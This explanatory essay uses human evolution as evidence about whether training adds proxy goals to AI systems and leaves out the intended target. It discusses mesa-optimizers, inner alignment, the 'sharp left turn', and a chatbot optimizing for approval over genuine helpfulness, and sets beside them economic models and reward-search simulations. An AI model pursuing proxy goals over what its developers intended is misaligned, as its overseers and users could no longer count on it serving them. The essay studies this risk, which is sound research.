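# Human evolution as evidence about learned goals: proxies added and targets omitted

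## What natural selection favours and what people came to want

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they help their carriers, or their carriers' relatives, to reproduce. It shaped the human brain, and with it much of what people want, such as sweet food, sex, friends, standing among their peers and the welfare of their children. Few people would say they want more copies of their genes. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat this as evidence about AI systems. Developers train present-day systems with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside a system until its outputs score well on some measure. These writers argue that if selection for reproduction produced creatures that pursue other things, training for helpfulness may produce systems that pursue something other than helpfulness.

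The argument contains two easily confused claims. The first is that optimization adds goals. People want sweetness for its own sake, although selection favoured a taste for it only because sweet food helped their ancestors survive and breed. The second is that optimization leaves its target out of the goals it produces. People do not value the spread of their genes for its own sake. Either claim could be true without the other, and evidence for one may not support the other.

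### Genes, relatives and Hamilton's rule

A gene can come in several versions, called alleles. Suppose one allele makes its carriers a little more inclined to store food for the winter. If they leave more surviving young than their neighbours, the allele will be more common in the next generation, and after enough generations the whole species may carry it. Alleles are common today because of what they did for their carriers in past environments, since selection cannot respond to future conditions.

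An allele can also spread through the offspring of relatives, because relatives are likely to carry copies of it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked this out mathematically in 1964. He defined an individual's inclusive fitness as its effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, each weighted by relatedness. A woman whose brother has six children therefore gains inclusive fitness only from any difference her help made to his reproduction.

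Relatedness, r, is the chance that a gene drawn from one individual is identical, by descent from a common ancestor, to the gene at the same place in another. It is 1/2 between full siblings and between parent and child, 1/4 for a nephew or grandchild, and 1/8 for a first cousin. It differs from overall genetic similarity, with which it is easily confused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the usual correction in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007): chimpanzees share 95 per cent of a person's genes, but variation within a population is what matters, and a variant that one woman carries has a 1/2 chance of being in her sister.

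Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which an allele for helping relatives will spread:

rb > c

Here b is the reproductive benefit to the relative who receives the help, and c is the reproductive cost to the helper. J. B. S. Haldane had already given a numerical example in 1955, in which a man can jump into a flooded river and save a child at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. If each life counts as one unit, b is 1 and c is 0.1. If the child is his own, rb is 0.5, five times c, and an allele that inclines people to jump will gain copies. For a nephew, rb is 0.25, and for a first cousin it is 0.125, barely above c. For a first cousin's child it is 0.0625, so the allele loses more copies than it saves.

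Hamilton's rule describes which alleles spread, not how animals reason. Gorrell and colleagues (2010) studied red squirrels in the Yukon and found that females took in orphaned pups when rb exceeded c and never when it was less than c. The squirrels presumably did not calculate this. Past selection had left them with dispositions that led them to act in line with the rule.

If natural selection is an optimizing process, its target on the usual account is inclusive fitness, which is what it rewards. The biologist E. O. Wilson came to reject inclusive fitness theory, but most of his colleagues kept it, and more than a hundred researchers signed a rebuttal. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects to treating fitness as a target at all.

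### Why a trait evolved and what its bearer wants

There are two good explanations for why people like sugar. The liking evolved because ancestors who had it took in more energy and left more descendants. People also like sugar because it tastes nice, and that is why a person reaches for a biscuit.

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) separates what natural selection favours from what people want, using the taste bud as an example. The taste for sugar evolved because, over many generations, ancestors who liked sugar ate apples and had children. All that is physically present in the tongue and brain is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. In a rich country, this adaptation can reduce reproduction, as when a desire for chocolate leads to weight gain, fewer dates and fewer children. What eating chocolate means is up to the person who eats it.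 Selection produced no mechanism to stop people liking sugar once it became plentiful, and too few generations have passed since then for selection to change the sensor.

The essay's title paraphrases John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who wrote in 1992 that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of people whose diet has too many calories and too few micronutrients. If taste buds worked to maximize fitness, these people would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, but they don't. According to a comment under Nate Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), biologists before the 1980s often modelled animals as if they sought to maximize inclusive fitness, but mostly as a convenient simplification. Tooby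 and Cosmides replaced this model with a collection of separate adaptations, each of which tracks something that used to correlate with fitness, such as food, mates, territory or kin.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants for what it leads to. A farmer who wants rain only for the crops, for example, stops wanting it once the irrigation works. The origin of a want does not determine which kind it is. Parental love evolved because it raised fitness, but parents do not love a child as a means to fitness. A person whose wants evolved could also want fitness for its own sake.

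Sweetness, sex and perhaps status are proxy goals, meaning that people want them for their own sake and that obtaining them was correlated with inclusive fitness while selection was at work. Some people think art is instead an invented goal that selection never specifically favoured. Biologists call it mismatch when the environment changes so that a proxy no longer correlates with fitness.

### The argument and its history

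Writers who use human evolution to predict how AI systems will behave seldom set out their reasoning in steps, but the steps are roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection is an optimizing process, and what it rewarded in human ancestors was inclusive fitness.
2. It produced brains that choose actions by their expected results, and that therefore have goals of their own.
3. Those goals include many things other than fitness, such as sweetness, sex and status.
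4. Inclusive fitness is not among them.
5. For most of human history the pursuit of these goals raised fitness. New technology then gave people ways to reach them that do not raise it, contraception above all.
6. Training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter: it rewards what a system does and does not write goals into it directly.
7. A capable trained system will therefore probably have final goals other than the one its training rewarded, and the difference will show when it gains options that it lacked in training.

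Premise 3 is that optimization adds goals, and premise 4 is that it omits its target. Authors have relied on these premises to very different degrees.

In 2007 Yudkowsky relied mostly on premise 3. In his essay on taste buds, he remarks that nobody deliberately trying to maximize their alleles' fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This works as an argument against pure fitness-maximizing, but it does not establish premise 4, since a person who cared somewhat about fitness and somewhat about taste would eat the cookie too. In *Thou Art Godshatter* he imagines pure fitness-maximizers, who eat because they have reasoned that food is necessary for reproduction and who see no point in sex with birth control. He contrasts them with actual people, in whom one criterion "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". He also claims there that fitness was omitted from what people want,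 writing that selection's single criterion "was not faithfully transmitted". His explanation is largely historical. Brains that learned from rewards such as the taste of fat existed for millions of years before any brain could reason about distant consequences, and when that reasoning appeared, it was used to get the rewards already in place. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century.

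*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced technical terms for the example. The base optimizer is the procedure that does the training. A trained system is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", if it itself searches among possible plans for those that score well on some internal criterion, which may differ from the one the training applied. The paper calls the task of closing that gap inner alignment and distinguishes it from outer alignment, the task of making the training signal express what the developers intend. In its illustration, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. It states premise 4 cautiously, saying that humans "tend not to place explicit value on evolution's objective", at least where that means the frequency of their alleles. A footnote concedes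 that the real situation is more complicated and offers the comparison as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. The paper analyses premise 3 in more detail, naming food, resources, community and mating as proxies that were easy for a brain to pursue directly.

By 2022 the argument had come to focus on the missing target, inclusive genetic fitness. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky writes that humans do not explicitly pursue fitness, and he concludes that training on an exact and simple measure does not produce a system that pursues that measure. He calls human evolution "the only case we know about". On his account, the connection between human wants and fitness survived the start of farming and broke late, when contraception and other technology arrived very fast by the standards of selection.

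Soares, MIRI's president, made a related point the same year in *A central AI alignment problem*, which introduced the phrase "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI system's abilities begin to work far outside the conditions of its training. Early humans unsurprisingly ate because they were hungry, since they could not have reasoned about inclusive fitness. Soares finds it striking that their descendants can reason about it and still do not eat for that reason. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. He argues that a mind learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different situations, but nothing comparable pulls its goals toward those its makers intended. If he is right, a system that comes to understand its training signal will not necessarily adopt that signal as a goal.

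Soares was more careful a few months later in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, which separates two claims. The first is that people do not literally optimize for inclusive fitness and "regularly trade other values off" against it, which is compatible with their giving fitness a small positive weight. The second, stronger claim is that an AI system would make a poor future if its values included human goods only in the way that human values include fitness. The fictional pessimist in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* rules out even a small weight on fitness, maintaining that the concept is not represented anywhere in human motivation.

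Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) returns to added goals, focusing on how hard they are to foresee. Its central case, as reported in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that prehistoric people who sought energy-rich food survived more often, but selection produced enjoyment of the taste of sugar, which modern people satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that supplies no energy. In another of the book's examples, recounted in the post *And it was surprisingly good*, aliens who know that human taste evolved to find energy would predict that humans crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but would not predict ice cream.

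*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, applies the point to training. It notes that a chatbot's training data fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well, and takes the view that current systems have picked up something closer to the second. On the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Soares described how a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became large after a "technological upgrade". In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he claims both that grown minds do not care about what their makers train them to care about and that they do care about assorted correlates of the training signal.

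### Weights on the target and on the proxies

Some notation keeps the two claims apart. Write T for the target and P₁, P₂ and so on for the other things an agent might want. The value that the agent places on an outcome for its own sake is then

value = w_T × T + Σ w_i × P_i

where each w is a weight. The weights cover final goals only. Someone who ate solely in order to reproduce would give food a weight of zero, however much she ate.

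The agent has an added goal if some w_i is above zero, so that it prefers more of that proxy even when the target is held fixed. It omits the target if w_T is zero, so that it does not care how much of the target there is when every proxy is held fixed. A weighted sum simplifies real wants, since people have their fill of things and how much they enjoy one often depends on another. The distinction still applies to any set of preferences, because one can ask whether a change in T alone, or in one P alone, matters to the agent. An agent can also omit only part of a target. A person who cares about having descendants of her own but gives no weight to her cousins' reproduction omits part of inclusive fitness and keeps the rest.

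There are four combinations.

| | Some proxy has weight | No proxy has weight |
|---|---|---|
| **The target has weight** | Addition without omission: an agent that wants fitness and also wants sweetness, sex or status | Neither: the pure fitness-maximizer that Yudkowsky imagines |
| **The target has no weight** | Addition with omission: people, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe them | Omission without addition: an organism with no final goals, such as a plant |

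Hubinger and colleagues point out that most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that selection fixed in advance.

Whether a positive weight on the intended goal makes an AI system safer depends on how its goals compete. Suppose that a system gives the intended goal a weight of 0.1 and some stray proxy a weight of 1, and that it can turn each unit of a resource into one unit of either. A system that maximizes the weighted sum will devote the whole resource to the proxy. The intended goal gets a share only if the system values further units of the proxy less and less, or if the two goals draw on different resources. Soares has something like this in mind when he warns that the best outcomes by one standard tend to lie at extremes, where standards that once agreed no longer do. Omitting the intended goal is therefore enough to produce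 the outcome he fears, but that outcome can also occur when the system gives the goal some weight.

The same arithmetic makes omission hard to establish from everyday behaviour. A couple might give the spread of their genes a weight of 0.1, give the money, sleep and years that another child would take a weight of 0.3, and decide against the child. A couple who give the spread of their genes no weight at all would make the same decision. Hubinger and colleagues offer the decision not to have children as a possible case of behaviour that serves fitness badly. It does serve fitness badly, but we can't infer from it whether a couple gives the spread of their genes a little weight or none.

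Two controlled comparisons can distinguish adding a proxy from omitting the target. A proxy test varies a proxy while holding the target fixed, and a target test does the reverse. For example, someone who does not intend to conceive may prefer sex with a condom to no sex. The expected number of children is the same either way, so the preference shows that the person values sex apart from reproduction. The choice between sex with and without contraception fails as a target test. It varies the expected number of children and leaves the sex much the same, but a child also changes a great deal else in the parents' lives.

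Target tests are harder to run. The agent has to know that the target differs between the options, or its indifference will reflect ignorance. The experimenter has to hold every proxy constant, including any they have not thought of, or an apparent preference for the target may be a preference for a proxy that changed with it. An experimenter who finds no preference also cannot fully distinguish an agent that gives the target no weight from one that gives it too little to measure. Thought experiments are meant to avoid the problem of changing proxies by stipulating that only the target changes. Soares, for example, asks whether parents would mind if their children exchanged their genomes for silicon.

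### Sugar, sucralose and oil

Food is a convenient example because sweetness and calories are easy to separate. Here the target is calories. Sugar is sweet and supplies calories, a drink sweetened with sucralose is sweet but supplies none, and cooking oil supplies calories but is not sweet. Each property scores 1 if present and 0 if absent, so plain water scores 0 on both. Three eaters weight these properties differently. The calorie-seeker gives calories a weight of 1 (w_T = 1) and sweetness a weight of 0. The sweetness-seeker gives calories a weight of 0 (w_T = 0) and sweetness a weight of 1. The mixed eater gives each a weight of 0.5.

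| Food | Sweetness | Calories | Value to the calorie-seeker | Value to the sweetness-seeker | Value to the mixed eater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sucralose drink | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Oil | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In a world that contains only sugar and water, the three behave identically. Each takes the sugar every time, and each would work equally hard to get it. More generally, if every unit of sweetness S brings k calories, then T equals kS and the value of any food is

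value = (w_T × k + w_S) × S

Only the sum in brackets affects what the eater chooses. Any split of that sum between calories and sweetness yields the same choices, diet and number of descendants, so selection cannot favour one split over another. The exception is an eater that puts no weight on either property, which has no reason to prefer sugar to water and will starve unless some reflex feeds it.

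A choice between the sucralose drink and water tests whether an eater wants the proxy, sweetness, because neither drink contains calories. The sweetness-seeker and the mixed eater choose the sucralose, while the calorie-seeker has no preference. A choice between oil and water tests whether an eater wants the target, calories, because neither is sweet. The calorie-seeker and the mixed eater choose the oil, while the sweetness-seeker has no preference. Together the two tests identify all four combinations of weights, which neither can do alone. Because the sweetness-seeker and the mixed eater both choose sucralose, its popularity shows that people want sweetness for its own sake but doesn't show whether they also want energy.

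Hubinger and colleagues describe the same structure in a trained system. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which it earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors then scores as well as one that seeks red things. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs blue doors, which correspond to the oil, and red objects that are not doors, which correspond to the sucralose. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that wants the button pressed acts exactly like one that wants the lamp lit. Anyone who inspects the timing of the reward can see that it depends on the lamp, but a procedure that selects systems by their behaviour does not use that information, because both systems press the button.

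The food example simplifies the human case in ways that affect how to test it. Even a person who craved energy for its own sake would be pursuing a proxy for fitness, because calories were useful to ancestors who often ran short of them but can harm their descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call human desires "proxies of proxies". Sweetness was also never a perfect guide to energy. Yudkowsky's ancestral menu includes roast rabbit as well as apples, and an eater who cared only for sweetness would have ignored the rabbit. People ate it, but this is weak evidence that they valued energy itself, since they also like the taste of fat and salt. Several proxies together can produce most of the behaviour that valuing calories would have produced. A person who prefers oil to water may therefore be responding to its taste or texture, and a fair test would have to supply the calories without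 them.

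## Theory and simulation: why selection can build proxies and leave out fitness

In the sugar example, calories were the target by assumption. The usual candidate for natural selection's target is inclusive fitness, but Kaj Sotala doubts that selection has any constant target. If it has none, human wants didn't leave out any particular target.

### Whether selection has one target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala imagines a breeder who owns 100 peppered moths and likes pale ones. A single gene with a light and a dark allele sets their colour. The light allele starts at a frequency of 0.60, so 36 moths carry two copies of it (light), 48 carry one (intermediate) and 16 carry none (dark). The breeder lets all 36 light moths breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones (36) and half of the dark ones (8). Each of these 80 moths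 contributes 100 sperm or eggs, each with one copy of the gene. The next generation receives 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones, and the light allele's frequency rises to 0.675.

An allele's fitness here is the number of copies it leaves for each copy it started with. This is 5,400/120, or 45, for the light allele and 2,600/80, or 32.5, for the dark allele. Sotala argues that the breeder was aiming for pale moths, not for these numbers, which measure how strongly his choices favoured the light allele. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark allele would have had the higher fitness, because whatever a process selects for has the highest fitness by definition. The arithmetic is the same if birds, rather than a breeder, remove the moths. Sotala concludes that natural selection, too, optimizes for particular traits, such as a colour that matches the background.

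Those traits change over time. Dark moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air cleared. Sometimes the population itself causes the change, because the advantage of a trait depends on how many others have it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Sotala takes two examples from a textbook. In the first, bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote can kill their neighbours while they are rare. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that make only the antidote take over. Then the antidote is useless too and disappears, and making the toxin is an advantage again. In the second, a bush evolves a trunk and shades its neighbours, which weaken and die. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and bear less fruit than the bushes did.

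The tree example shows that selection can lower a population's average fitness, but selection still favors individuals that outbreed their rivals. Suppose a bush among bushes bears 10 fruit and a tree among bushes bears 12, while a bush among trees bears 4 and a tree among trees bears 6. As trees take over, the average falls from 10 to 6, but at every stage a plant with a trunk bears more fruit than one without.

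In a comment under Sotala's post, Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, accepted most of the biology but denied that selection picks traits arbitrarily. Moth populations darken when dark moths survive better and lighten when light moths do, so survival and reproduction are closer to being the target of selection than any list of colours is. In Gao's view, the breeder differs from the birds because he can choose a colour at random and then arrange the moths' circumstances so that this colour improves fitness. In the wild, the circumstances come first and determine which colour has the advantage.

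Gao also argued that the case for worrying about AI does not need a fixed target. A program that learns Go by playing copies of itself may find that a tactic wins early in training, while its opponents are weak, and stops winning once they learn to defend against it. Gao's argument requires only that ancestral conditions favoured certain drives because of their results, that people still have those drives, and that those drives now have different results. Sotala replied that training rewards a Go program for winning throughout, whereas selection favours the toxin at one time and its absence at another. He thinks this difference should make AI systems more reliable than people, because a developer can reward the same thing from start to finish.

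Sotala and Gao agree on a good deal. Sotala accepts that a drive, once established, keeps operating even when it no longer produces the results it evolved for, and that a goal learned in training may therefore fail to carry over to new conditions. He rejects the stronger claim that human history gives reason to expect AI behaviour to depart from its training beyond recognition. Gao replied that the weaker claim was the whole argument and was enough.

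Gao's version relies only on added goals, and Sotala's objection does not undermine it. The claim that selection left out its target is more vulnerable, because it depends on how one describes the target. If selection favoured caring for one's offspring, most parents seem to have acquired what it favoured. If it favoured inclusive fitness, which also covers nieces and cousins and takes a different form in every environment, hardly anyone wants it for its own sake. Sotala is right that selection looks worse at instilling its target under the second description than under the first.

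### Why wants attach to cues

Economists who model the evolution of preferences mostly avoid this dispute. They take reproductive success as the target and ask why people want anything else. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, answer that the reason is incomplete knowledge. Economists represent wants by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and assume that people choose the option with the highest expected number. According to Samuelson and Swinkels, an agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would do best if its utility depended on descendants alone. Any extra liking for food or sex would sometimes lead it to a worse choice.

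Mutations can adjust a liking for a food far more easily than they can supply knowledge of nutrition. If animals vary in how much they like carrots, selection will favour whichever degree of liking best serves reproduction, however complicated the chemistry linking carrots to health. An animal that ate carrots in order to have healthy young would have to be born knowing about vitamin A, what it does in the body and how that affects reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that a summary of what people now know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages and would probably still guide us less well than taste does.

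The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies Yudkowsky's earlier point, that rewards came before reasoning, to squirrels. A squirrel that hoarded nuts in order to pass on its genes would need to understand how winter, hunger and mating are connected. A simple urge to hoard required no such understanding, and even a slight urge helped at once. Yudkowsky and Soares explain taste in the same way. Selection could have made animals seek nutrition as such only through genes for a concept of health, for knowing which flavours go with healthy food, and for connecting this knowledge to appetite. Connecting a sugar sensor to an existing reward system was much easier. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, likewise trace the brain's way of implementing utility to before hunting and gathering.

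Squirrels' urge to hoard is far from ideal. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a few studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where the nuts were. They suggest that a squirrel that planned might hide its nuts in safer and more memorable places and outcompete the others. But selection could not favour such a squirrel until mutation had produced one.

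This history explains why the earliest brains had no goal of fitness, but not why brains that could reason about distant consequences failed to acquire one later. Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) analysed why utility functions evolved, and Samuelson and Swinkels summarize an argument about learning from his work of that year that partly explains the later failure. Animals have to learn by experience which foods are most useful where they live. If descendants were their only reward, they would have too few results to learn from. Suppose each child has a 55 per cent chance of surviving on one diet and a 50 per cent chance on another. By the usual statistical standards, a parent would need about 1,560 children on each diet to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An animal that finds some meals more satisfying than others gets a result every time it eats.

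### When a reckoning of fitness earns a weight

A small calculation shows when selection would favour an animal that considered fitness as well as sweetness. The animal chooses between two foods, one of which is better for its fitness. Sweetness points to the better food 80 per cent of the time. The animal can also use what it understands of food and reproduction to estimate which food is better, and this estimate is right 60 per cent of the time. The errors are independent, so the estimate is no more likely to be wrong when sweetness points to the worse food.

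When sweetness and the reckoning agree, the animal can follow either. Sweetness is right and the reckoning wrong in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 per cent of all choices, and the reverse is true in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent. The animal therefore does best to follow sweetness whenever the two disagree, which makes it right 80 per cent of the time. An animal that never reckoned would be right just as often, and if reckoning takes time or energy, omitting the target is an advantage.

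Suppose the animal also has a second cue, fattiness, which is right 75 per cent of the time, and its reckoning is right 70 per cent of the time. The best rule is now to follow the majority of the three. All three are right in 42 per cent of choices. Only the reckoning is wrong in another 18 per cent, only fattiness in 14 per cent, and only sweetness in 10.5 per cent. The majority is therefore right 84.5 per cent of the time. Without the reckoning, the animal would be right only 80 per cent of the time, because it would have to follow sweetness whenever the two cues disagreed.

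The reckoning now has a weight, w_T, above zero, so a change in what the animal believes about fitness can change its choice while both cues stay the same. This is mostly due to the second cue. A reckoning that was right only 60 per cent of the time would add nothing to sweetness alone, but it would raise the score from 80 to 81 per cent by deciding between the two cues when they disagree. Any reckoning that was right more than four times in seven would help a little.

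Suppose next that the environment changes and sweetness points to the better food only 30 per cent of the time.

| What the animal goes by | Right choices before the change | Right choices after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness alone | 80% | 30% |
| Majority of sweetness, fattiness and reckoning | 84.5% | 64.5% |
| Reckoning alone, if right 70% of the time | 70% | 70% |

The animal that goes by the majority suffers less from the mismatch than the animal that follows sweetness, although it would now do better to trust its reckoning alone. Selection favored going by the majority because it gave 4.5 more right choices in every hundred under the old conditions, and the protection against the mismatch was a side effect.

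The calculation overstates how much a reckoning of fitness would add. Real animals judge a food's value partly by its taste, so the reckoning will often be wrong when sweetness is, and it will add less than 4.5 points. A third cue such as smell would also produce 84.5 per cent if it was right 70 per cent of the time. Selection would therefore add a reckoning of fitness only if that was easier to build than another taste, and the example of carrots and vitamin A suggests that it usually was not.

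### A model in which the target keeps its weight

Samuelson and Swinkels reach a firmer result because they assume an agent that already has beliefs about its own success, which might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent decides only whether to accept an option, such as a chance to eat. Its probability of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It cannot observe p or q directly, but it gets a noisy signal about each. It must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, even if one signal is much less reliable than the other. This restriction represents the fact that no brain starts life with accurate expectations about every kind of situation.

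The agent gives a weight of w_T to success and a weight of w_P to the act of accepting, such as the pleasure of eating. If d is its estimate of p − q, it accepts when

w_T × d + w_P > 0

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choices, so Samuelson and Swinkels set w_T to 1 and ask which w_P gives the highest chance of success. The best w_P makes the agent indifferent at the estimate where accepting and rejecting are actually equally good on average. If the agent already judges these borderline cases correctly, the best w_P is zero and it should care only about success. Otherwise, the best w_P gives it a liking or dislike for the act itself that offsets its error.

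In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is random noise between 0 and 1. They calculate that the best w_P is 1/3, which raises the agent's success rate from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. Perfect information would raise it to about 55.6 per cent. An agent with the same liking for the act but no weight on success would always accept, and succeed only 50 per cent of the time. More generally, they point out that a w_T of zero or less is strictly maladaptive in their model, so selection there adds a goal and keeps its target.

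A target can keep its weight and still have no effect on behaviour. Suppose that when the agent's estimate is d, the true difference averages a + b × d. The best w_P is then a/b. If a is 0.1, w_P is 0.2 when b is 0.5, but 2 when b is 0.05 and the estimate is almost uninformative. Since d is never below −1, an agent with a w_P of 2 accepts whatever its estimate is. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to the urge to blink, which nobody can resist for long, presumably because our ancestors seldom had good evidence that they should resist it.

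The best w_P corrects an error, so it can differ widely from the action's value for fitness. An agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship, however much courtship matters to reproduction. The model also allows wants that would be hard to predict from the target. For example, people struggle to resist cashews on the table but easily leave them in the pantry. Samuelson and Swinkels use the example of a hunter who judges the dangers of a hunt well but the risk of famine badly to show how such a want could raise fitness. If he liked steak more, he would eat when he should, but he would also go on hunts he should avoid. If he instead finds it unpleasant to leave a steak in front of him uneaten, he eats what is at hand and still judges each hunt sensibly. On this account, the struggle with temptation is itself useful and would exist even without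 a mismatch between ancestral and modern conditions.

The finding that the target keeps its weight depends heavily on how the model treats information. The model's agent can use what it learns about its surroundings only by forming beliefs about success, so an agent that did not value success would ignore everything it learned. Real animals can respond in other ways. For example, a hunter who fears leopards will turn back when he sees fresh tracks, even if he has no view about his chances of reproducing. Samuelson and Swinkels consider giving the agent a fear of predators, a taste for meat and a dislike of exertion, but argue that selection cannot attach a separate utility to every kind of action. That is a good reason to expect gaps in a set of proxies, but it does not show that a concern for fitness would fill them.

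### Inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, divide useful knowledge into two kinds. Some facts stayed the same over evolutionary time, for instance that fatty food is a vital source of energy, and selection could shape wants to fit them. Other facts are local, such as where today's prey is, and only the individual can find them out. Rayo and Robson assume that individuals are born ignorant of the lasting facts and that their utility functions do not vary with local circumstances. They also assume that fitness depends on the individual's actions and on an unknown state of the world, and that a higher state makes more of every action worthwhile. Given these assumptions, they prove that a utility function of the following form leads to the best choice that both kinds of information allow:

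utility = offspring + an added term

Offspring alone would almost never do so, because the individual would then have nothing to go on except local information.

A forager must decide how far to walk for food, and his fitness falls with the square of the difference between the distance he walks and the best distance. Inherited information, drawn from his ancestors' experience, puts the best distance at 10 kilometres, while local information puts it at 20. If λ is the inherited information's share of the total precision, and λ is 0.9, the best estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20, or 11 kilometres. A forager who wanted only offspring and had only the local information would walk 20. For him to walk 11, his utility function must also include a dislike of departing from 10 kilometres, with a weight of λ/(1 − λ) relative to offspring, which here is 9. If λ is 0.5, the weight is 1. Offspring drop out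 of the utility function only in the limit where inherited information is infinitely more precise than local information.

Rayo and Robson illustrate the idea with a trek across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. A strong inherited fear of bears serves hikers well because they seldom have a good reason to approach one. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and their own judgment on the bank is a better guide than an inherited fear.

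This theorem rules out an individual who wants offspring and nothing else, but it cannot establish that offspring are among the things he wants. Rayo and Robson include offspring in the utility function, but they observe that utility can be divided up in other ways. The number of offspring is itself a function of the individual's action and the state of the world, so one can rewrite the same utility function in terms of the action and the state, without mentioning offspring. The forager might simply want to walk as far as the game requires, and also dislike straying far from 10 kilometres. He would make every choice that the offspring-wanting forager makes, so his choices could not reveal whether he wanted offspring, just as choices in a world of sugar and water could not reveal who wanted calories.

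### Simulations that search for reward functions

In simulations, researchers can run selection and then inspect what the evolved agents want. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each simulated creature had one small neural network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation as good or bad. Its genes fixed the rating network at birth, and during its lifetime it learned to act in ways that led to higher ratings. A creature whose genes rated carnivores as good would get better at approaching them, which would eventually get it eaten. Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced populations that survived to the end of the simulation more often than either did alone.

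Batali and Grundy (1996) also simulated evolving populations in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*. They note that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has some innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its fitness. Pain, for example, discourages an animal from doing many of the things that would injure it. They argue that this evaluation system has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

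Ackley and Littman's creatures could not value fitness itself. Their rating networks received only what the creatures could sense of their surroundings, so anything they valued had to be a proxy. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) ran a search in which fitness could appear among the rewards. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and a reward function specifies how much reward each situation gives. They defined the optimal reward function as the one whose learners achieve the highest average fitness over a range of environments. The experimenters use fitness to compare reward functions, but the learner receives only the reward.

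Their agents lived on a six-by-six grid that barriers divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved an agent's hunger for one time step, and every step without hunger added one point to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. The food and water stayed put during an agent's life but were in different corners for different agents. An inherited reward could therefore express the fact that water matters, and each agent had to learn for itself where the water was. The experimenters tested 3,240 reward functions, which gave values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one had these values:

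| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward function kept the fitness term and added another. Relieving hunger raises the reward by 0.51 for an agent that is not thirsty, and relieving thirst raises it by 0.04 for a hungry agent, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. (Being thirsty earns a higher reward than not being thirsty in the bottom row, but Singh and colleagues left those cases out of their analysis because the agents were so rarely free of hunger.) Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst in hungry agents. Fitness peaked when this penalty was 0.04, and it was higher than under the fitness-based reward only when the penalty was within a narrow range. Some other reward functions kept the agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but made this so rewarding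 that the agents gained little fitness.

In theory, an agent with unlimited time could learn from the hunger reward alone that it has to drink before it can eat, because the learning method eventually finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. The agents' lives were finite, so the thirst penalty probably helped by making them learn to drink sooner. That fits Samuelson and Swinkels's finding that only an agent with imperfect understanding needs added goals. Sorg's 2011 dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, which Singh and Lewis supervised, likewise treats reward design as a problem about bounded agents, which have limited time, memory or computing power.

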